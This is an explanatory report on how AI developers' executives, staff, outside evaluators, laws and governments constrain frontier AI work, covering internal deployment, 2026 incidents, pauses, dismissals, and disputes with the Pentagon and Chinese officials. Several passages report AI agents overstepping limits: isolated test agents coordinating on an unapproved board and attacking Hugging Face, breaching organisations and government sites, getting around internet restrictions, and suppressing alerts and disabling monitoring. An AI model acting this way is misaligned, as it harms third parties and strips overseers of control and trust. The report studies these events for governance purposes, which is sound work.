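Most of these promises take effect when a company prepares to release a model. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before deployment. An executive may be able to avoid these tests and the deployment review by using a model only inside the company.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's code and computers. The company may also use it for AI research, including work on its own successor. If such a model covertly pursued aims that its developers didn't intend, it could affect the next model before anyone outside the company knew about either.

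Stix and colleagues looked at other industries and found that rules on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals often apply to laboratory work, long before anyone sells a product. They recommended that AI developers test models for covert misbehaviour before internal use and set rules on which staff may use them. An oversight board would decide on internal deployment, and a separate team would monitor it. They also recommended that developers share information about internal models with governments and that the two prepare joint emergency plans.

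Researchers constantly run unfinished models, partly to find out what is wrong with them, so a formal review before every experiment would stall safety work along with other research. A company could instead require a review when staff want to give a model new permissions, such as internet access or the ability to change important code. Most experiments could then go ahead without a review, while those in which a mistake could do damage outside the laboratory would still get one.

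### The incidents of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arose from an internal OpenAI test of its agents' cybersecurity capabilities. METR staff who investigated the attack found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, which ended on 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

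Working out what had happened was also difficult. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take one person about 29 working weeks, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt admitting that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

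Other developers and testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had also seen its models go beyond the intended limits of a test. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, which makes the isolation of the test environment very important. People at both companies trusted that isolation without properly checking it, and an internal audit is well suited to such checks.

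OpenAI also had gaps in its supervision of agents doing ordinary internal work. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited an early October report in which OpenAI said that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that in September a company representative blamed the incidents on too few measures for detecting misbehaviour and on models that developed faster than expected.

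CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that developers disclosed several breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had found them. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics site. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company took "way too long" to inform his government, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

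No public evidence shows that an executive overrode a safety decision in any of these cases. These cases are better evidence of weak governance, since no release review covered the tests.

### When companies stopped themselves

OpenAI paused some of its own work several times that summer and autumn. In early August it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from graded attempts, on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's account, traced this pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in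 which agents had probed American government websites.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the tests prevented more break-ins of the same kind, but it also suspended one of the checks on Anthropic's models.

These pauses all followed incidents, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. That same week, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Withholding Astra therefore probably cost OpenAI less than cancelling its only new product would have.

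The pauses are good evidence that executives will accept a delay of some weeks when they or the public are worried, but not that anyone could have forced a delay on an unwilling chief executive. Neither company has said that a risk officer, auditor or board committee ordered its pause.

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This is a reasonable argument, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change at length. But the people the rule was meant to bind rewrote it themselves, before keeping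 it required a major sacrifice.

Anthropic paused some of its work six months later anyway, so it didn't need the pledge for a short pause. The pledge would have mattered during a long pause, because a chief executive has the most reason to look for an exception when competitors are catching up and investors are complaining.

Anthropic had made such a revision before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level precautions without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed warning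 signs originally promised.

Other developers explained less. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version in August left them out. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity threshold, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Google DeepMind had earlier given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version of its framework referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. That version also replaced the names of the three internal councils that reviewed the company's decisions with "appropriate governance function".

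### Protected dissent

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. They can rarely stop the work themselves, but they can report the problem to a manager, a director, a regulator or a journalist. A chief executive can discourage such reports without punishing anyone for dissent itself, because confidentiality rules are broad and employees who talk to outsiders about safety may well break one. Even a justified dismissal may make colleagues more cautious if they don't know the real reason for it.

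On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was on the safety team and the other two worked on alignment, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Balesni previously worked at Apollo Research, where he co-wrote the report on internal deployment.

The inquiry reportedly began with a September article about Astra's design, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal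 Chats*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Greenblatt was one of the people OpenAI had let into its offices that summer to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in an open letter to the company's board and safety bodies. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't specify what the three had shared.

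The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to their letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They also wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

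Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. In OpenAI's favour, some of the three had criticised it and the rest of the industry in public for weeks without losing their jobs. In September Korbak had written that he was happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. The design of a leading model is also a genuine trade secret. On the other side, OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. Silicon could not establish what they had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both accounts of the 2026 dismissals could be largely true if the three broke a confidentiality rule because they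 thought outside experts needed the information.

A California law, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers since 1 January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The company may not punish these employees for reporting their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns.

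METR and Redwood Research are not on that list, so SB 53 probably didn't protect the three researchers if they gave information to either organization. An employee who wants the law's protection has to approach officials, who may know little about AI, instead of independent researchers who could judge whether the concern is serious.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need the company to give them access, even though their promotions don't depend on its chief executive. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 developers had promised not to interfere with evaluators' findings.

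Anthropic changed its position in October 2026 and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models off limits. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public.

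Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

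In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November fall short of that:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers without detection | Four months, with staff OpenAI has approved for interviews |
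| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four has access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

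OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concluded that the arrangement isn't independent. Mowshowitz took a milder view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog, thezvi. He welcomed the work and thought the evaluators were credible, but noted that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That check would be the most useful one if the concern is a chief executive who ignores the rules.

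An evaluator can't stop a launch at either company. It can embarrass the company by publishing its findings, but an executive can limit this by narrowing the evaluation's scope, choosing a friendlier evaluator or not renewing the agreement. Altman could scale back his promise because it wasn't binding.

### What the law can compel

Among those who can restrain a chief executive, government officials see the least of the company's daily work, but the chief executive can't dismiss them or rewrite their rules alone.

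| Obligation | What it can compel | From |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A published safety framework, reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Act, European Union | Information, access for testing, and changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market | 2 August 2026 for enforcement |
| White House accord | Nothing | 29 September 2026 |
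| RAISE Act, New York | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine can be up to $1 million, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can also reduce their exposure by promising less, since vague commitments are hard to violate. New York's fines are similar for a first violation and rise to $3 million for later ones. California doesn't require an outside audit, but Illinois has passed a law on audits of frontier developers.

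The European Union has the strongest powers. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company of Anthropic's size, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would have been of little use against the July test at OpenAI. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and thought the word "deploy" could often cover internal use, though companies would presumably argue otherwise.

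The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, but it has had some effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

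California has also turned to older laws. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew to be dangerous, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

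Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the fines would total only $200,000, although a court might count violations differently. The order he is asking for matters more than the fines because it would require OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments whether or not it planned to release anything. No chief executive could change the order without going back to the judge.

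## Political pressure on commercial AI developers

A government controls things that an AI developer needs now, including chips, export licences and government contracts. Officials can use these to change a company's plans without waiting for a new law or a lawsuit. The chief executive may then override the engineers to please an official, or may refuse and lose business.

### How officials can apply pressure

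| Lever | What it mostly changes |
|---|---|
| Government contracts | What users may do with a model, and which extra tests it must pass |
| Supply of chips | How fast a company can train, and on which hardware |
| Export licences and orders | Who may use a model, and from when |
| Investigations | What a company records, tests and discloses |
| Travel limits | Whom researchers can meet and where they can work |
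| Public threats | Any of the above, if the company believes the threat |

A contract can add tests as well as remove limits. The US Defense Department, for example, evaluates each new version of Anthropic's model Claude before its staff use it. Control over chips mainly affects the speed of development, but it can also affect technical choices, because engineers have to rewrite much of their software to train on another manufacturer's chips.

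Threats are easy to make because an official doesn't need the legal power to carry them out. If a company gives in quietly, there is no decision for a judge to review and little for journalists to find. The best-known cases therefore involve companies that refused, or that complied and got into trouble, and these may not be typical.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that had a stock of powerful Nvidia chips, according to Daily Sabah. In January 2025 it released R1, a cheap reasoning model that performed about as well as its American rivals. DeepSeek became a national champion, and officials began to care which chips it used.

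According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises a Financial Times report, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train R2, the successor to R1, on the Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only for inference, the less demanding work of answering users' questions. These problems delayed R2, which DeepSeek had planned to launch in May 2025. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have released a model called R2 since.

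Industry sources told the Financial Times that Chinese chips lagged behind Nvidia's in stability, connectivity and software. Stability matters most in training, when thousands of chips work on the same calculation and a fault in one can halt them all. During inference, a faulty chip interrupts only the users it is serving. If a training run uses 10,000 chips and each fails once every five years on average, one will fail about every 4.4 hours. If each recovery takes half an hour, the company loses about 10% of its computing time, or about 36% if the chips fail five times as often.

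The Chinese technology site 36Kr later published a fuller account, which ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translated. It said DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025. An insider said the company was adapting to different chips at the time and that colleagues disagreed about the direction of training. Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive, also made demands, which his staff found hard to turn into a workable compromise. This may be the same failure that the Financial Times described.

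DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in late April 2026. Its researchers put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, though ChinaTalk thought the gap was larger. Huawei confirmed that its Ascend systems could support V4. DeepSeek apparently still trained it on Nvidia chips, although ChinaTalk calls this a fact in one passage and only probable in another. Some reports alleged that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, a claim Nvidia called far-fetched.

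### Why V4 took so long

DeepSeek's V4 came out 16 months after V3, the base model for R1. Official pressure is one of at least four possible reasons for the long gap.

The Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to move away from Nvidia chips, but not that they had ordered it to. DeepSeek was able to return to Nvidia chips for training, and nobody has reported that officials punished it. It therefore seems to have had some freedom to reject the advice, although it may have lost months by following it first.

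Liang's demands are a separate cause only if they were his own idea. He had said in 2024 that China should contribute to technological innovation instead of free riding on it, so he may have wanted to show that Huawei's chips worked as much as any official did. The insider quoted by 36Kr didn't say what Liang had demanded. As DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, he was probably entitled to set its direction, so the account doesn't describe executive interference.

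DeepSeek was also short of money. Liang spent the year after R1 on research instead of building a product that could pay for it. According to 36Kr, he refused a deal that would have given another company a 20% stake, and DeepSeek did not open itself to outside investors until mid-April 2026. It postponed training V4 to generate images and video because it lacked cash and computing power. The Shanghai news site The Paper found that DeepSeek had lost core staff to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and DeepRoute.ai. These departures may have contributed to the delay, but some of the staff may also have left because of it.

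The fourth possible reason is the American export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Without them, Chinese officials would have had less reason to promote Huawei. But the controls can't explain the whole delay, because they applied to DeepSeek's Chinese competitors too. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, partly by renting computing power in other countries. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek, more than any other Chinese developer, was expected to show that Chinese chips were good enough, and that this expectation probably led to the failed run.

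The attempt to use Huawei's chips therefore probably delayed DeepSeek by several months, and officials probably had a part in it. The evidence comes almost entirely from unnamed sources, and none of it concerns safety tests.

### American controls in late 2026

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.AI) had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a very large model due that month. One source blamed this partly on American companies' success in preventing distillation, which is training a model on a more capable model's answers. The rule was too new to have caused the original delay, but the source said the rule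 could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent from overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told The Business Times that losing all overseas access could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Moonshot had not yet lost that access. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to keep doing so, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

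DeepSeek's experiment with Chinese chips may yet prove useful, despite its drawbacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that DeepSeek and Zhipu had been building systems with Huawei, and that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba also expect Chinese developers to depend more on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If developers can train successfully on these chips, the officials who encouraged DeepSeek to switch will have been right about the direction, although they pushed for it too early.

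### Travel limits

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to other press reports that March, some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. These accounts relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule shows how many people the travel restrictions cover.

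Nobody has shown that travel limits on Chinese AI researchers delayed a model. The limits would make it harder for foreign companies to hire these researchers, which might help DeepSeek keep staff, but they wouldn't stop its staff from joining Tencent or ByteDance. They would also reduce contact with safety researchers in other countries.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The best account of the dispute that followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, because it draws on the emails between the two sides and on undisputed facts.

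Anthropic's usage policy barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do or switch off a model once the department had it. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

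Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the limit on surveillance was needed because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, and the limit on autonomous warfare because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for it.

Hegseth met him on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

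Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during a six-month transition. Hegseth then ordered the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

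His staff wrote the justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a four-page memo dated 2 March, the next working day. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth's ban on other companies was potentially much more expensive for Anthropic than losing the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns.

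### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, of the California court, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

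The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the designation didn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

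By then, government lawyers had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in military use. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory change it through updates. Other developers also train their own models, so those that limit military use may have reason to worry about this argument.

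Both rulings stand for now. The department can prohibit contractors from using Claude on department work, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

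### Whether the pressure changed Anthropic's policy

Ordinary bargaining seems to have won more concessions from Anthropic than the threats did. The company gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, and nothing in Lin's order suggests that it later gave up the remaining two.

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, which dropped its promise to pause, took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon influenced the change, because the promise concerned dangerous capabilities rather than military use, and the company must have written the new version before the meeting.

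The dispute may affect other developers more than Anthropic, though a company that gives up a restriction because of it is unlikely to say so. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called that agreement's safeguards "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions could discourage experts from speaking openly about the risks of AI.

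### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive didn't give details of the national security concern. The company believed that the government had learned of a bypass method, apparently for the models' safeguards.

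Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the US directive had not required this. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The interruption was temporary, and the company released an updated model, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

The directive, which was meant to make the models safer, also applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Any of them who were testing the models would have had to stop, which could have delayed some safety work.

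Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified, because the government didn't publish its evidence. It may have been, since a serious flaw in a widely available model can require action within hours. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent, based on technical facts and set out in law.

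### Turnover at the government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models, could provide technical facts for such decisions. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation.

Three heads of CAISI left in about a year. The administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Chris Fall, the third to leave, took over in April 2026 and resigned three months later.

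Someone with ties to a developer has a conflict of interest when testing its models or those of its rivals. But many of the people who know how to test the most capable models learned to do so at the companies that build them. CAISI could keep a director with such ties out of tests of a former employer's models, although this might be awkward for a small agency with only a few leading developers to test.

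The effect of the turnover on CAISI's testing is unclear, because no public figures seem to show whether it tested fewer models or spent less time on each. The technical staff may have carried on much as before. A director matters more for getting access to models, because developers have mostly let CAISI test them voluntarily, and each new director has to rebuild the developers' trust. Frequent changes of director probably also make it harder for the centre to defend an unwelcome result against a minister or a company.

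The instability extended beyond CAISI. The Information reports that staff turnover, disputes over authority and clashing views disrupted the administration's plan to regulate AI lightly. This may help explain why one department punished Anthropic for restricting Claude while another ordered it to restrict Claude further.

### Investigations and public criticism

Politicians and regulators can also use publicity and demands for information to make developers more careful. The Australian prime minister, for example, complained that OpenAI was slow to report its agent's break-in. In September 2026 Axios reported that the US senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

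The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

An investigation can change behaviour even if it ends without a penalty. Executives who expect to answer questions under oath have a reason to wait for test results and to record why they approved a release. They also have a reason to put less in writing, and lawyers may advise staff not to discuss problems with outside researchers. Investigators can reduce this caution about sharing information by asking for specific records, such as the dates when testers got access to a model.

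There is little evidence so far that these inquiries slowed developers. OpenAI had paused some training before Hawley began his inquiry, and it later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The company also signed the voluntary White House accord in September, perhaps partly to avoid stricter rules.

### When political direction is legitimate

AI models can harm people who never agreed to use them. Voters can't remove the head of a private company as they can an elected government, which is a good reason to let governments set limits on what developers do. Hegseth argued similarly that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

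Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is largely a technical question. Congress could allow AI to choose targets, and generals could accept a high rate of mistakes, but neither decision would make Claude more accurate. The department already had its own procedure for testing new versions of Claude, so it could have tested Amodei's claim instead of threatening his company.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to defend as a technical judgement, because how closely a government may watch its citizens is mainly a matter for legislators and courts. A company can still refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, as long as the government can buy from somebody else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another, so Anthropic didn't have a veto over military policy. If one company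 were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would come much closer to a veto, and the case for compelling it would be stronger.

Chinese chip policy also mixes political and technical decisions. A government can reasonably accept slower progress to depend less on a foreign supplier, although the democratic argument for letting officials make that choice is weaker in China, where voters can't remove them. Engineers are better placed to judge whether a training run will work on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek apparently returned to Nvidia after its runs on Huawei's chips failed, which suggests that officials didn't insist on Huawei whatever the results.

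The test for executive interference can also apply to governments, with the law in place of company rules. Ending Anthropic's contract would have been legitimate by that test, but under Lin's ruling, trying to cut the company off from every military contractor was not. The appeals court's split decision shows that judges can disagree about what the law allows, and even a lawful order can rest on poor technical judgement. But unlike scientists working on a dictator's weapons programme, Anthropic could at least refuse, keep operating and challenge the government in court.

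## How rulers slowed or sped up their own nuclear weapons programmes

The dictators of Iraq and Libya spent years trying to get nuclear weapons and never succeeded, even though a dictator can fund a weapons programme without asking a legislature and can jail scientists who refuse to work on it. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans argues that such rulers fail largely because they have so much power over their scientists.

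### Seventeen attempts

Hymans, a political scientist, counted 17 countries whose leaders had firmly decided to build nuclear weapons, leaving out those that had only explored the idea. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Six failed, and Iran's outcome was still uncertain. The table shows eight of the projects.

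| Country | Project began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success after 4 years |
| China | 1955 | Success after 9 years |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned after 33 years |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Success after 18 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | Success after 5 years |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned after 13 years |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success after 29 years |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned after 9 years |

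Most experts expected the opposite, because the science had become widely known and a black market had grown up for the equipment. The decline in the success rate is probably not a coincidence. If the starting date made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 95 chance that all six failures would fall after 1970. The increase in duration is less certain, since the later average is based on three projects that took 5, 18 and 29 years. Hymans warns that every list of past weapons projects is unreliable, though he says the other lists show the same trends.

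### How meddling is supposed to slow a project

The explanation begins with a distinction Hymans takes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and strong institutions discourage a leader from interfering in officials' technical decisions. In a neo-patrimonial state, power belongs to a "big man" whose wishes matter more than any rule, and officials expect him to interfere. Real states lie between these extremes and can move over time.

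A neo-patrimonial ruler who badly wants a bomb is likely to meddle in the project himself or let a favourite do so. He may set impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones, and use greed and fear to make scientists work harder. The scientists lose control over their work and then lose their commitment to it. They hide mistakes because admitting them is dangerous, and they avoid decisions they might be blamed for. Effort goes into the wrong tasks and nobody corrects this in time, so the project slows down or fails. Hymans adds in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the more a ruler wants the bomb, the more he will usually interfere, and so the more harm he may do.

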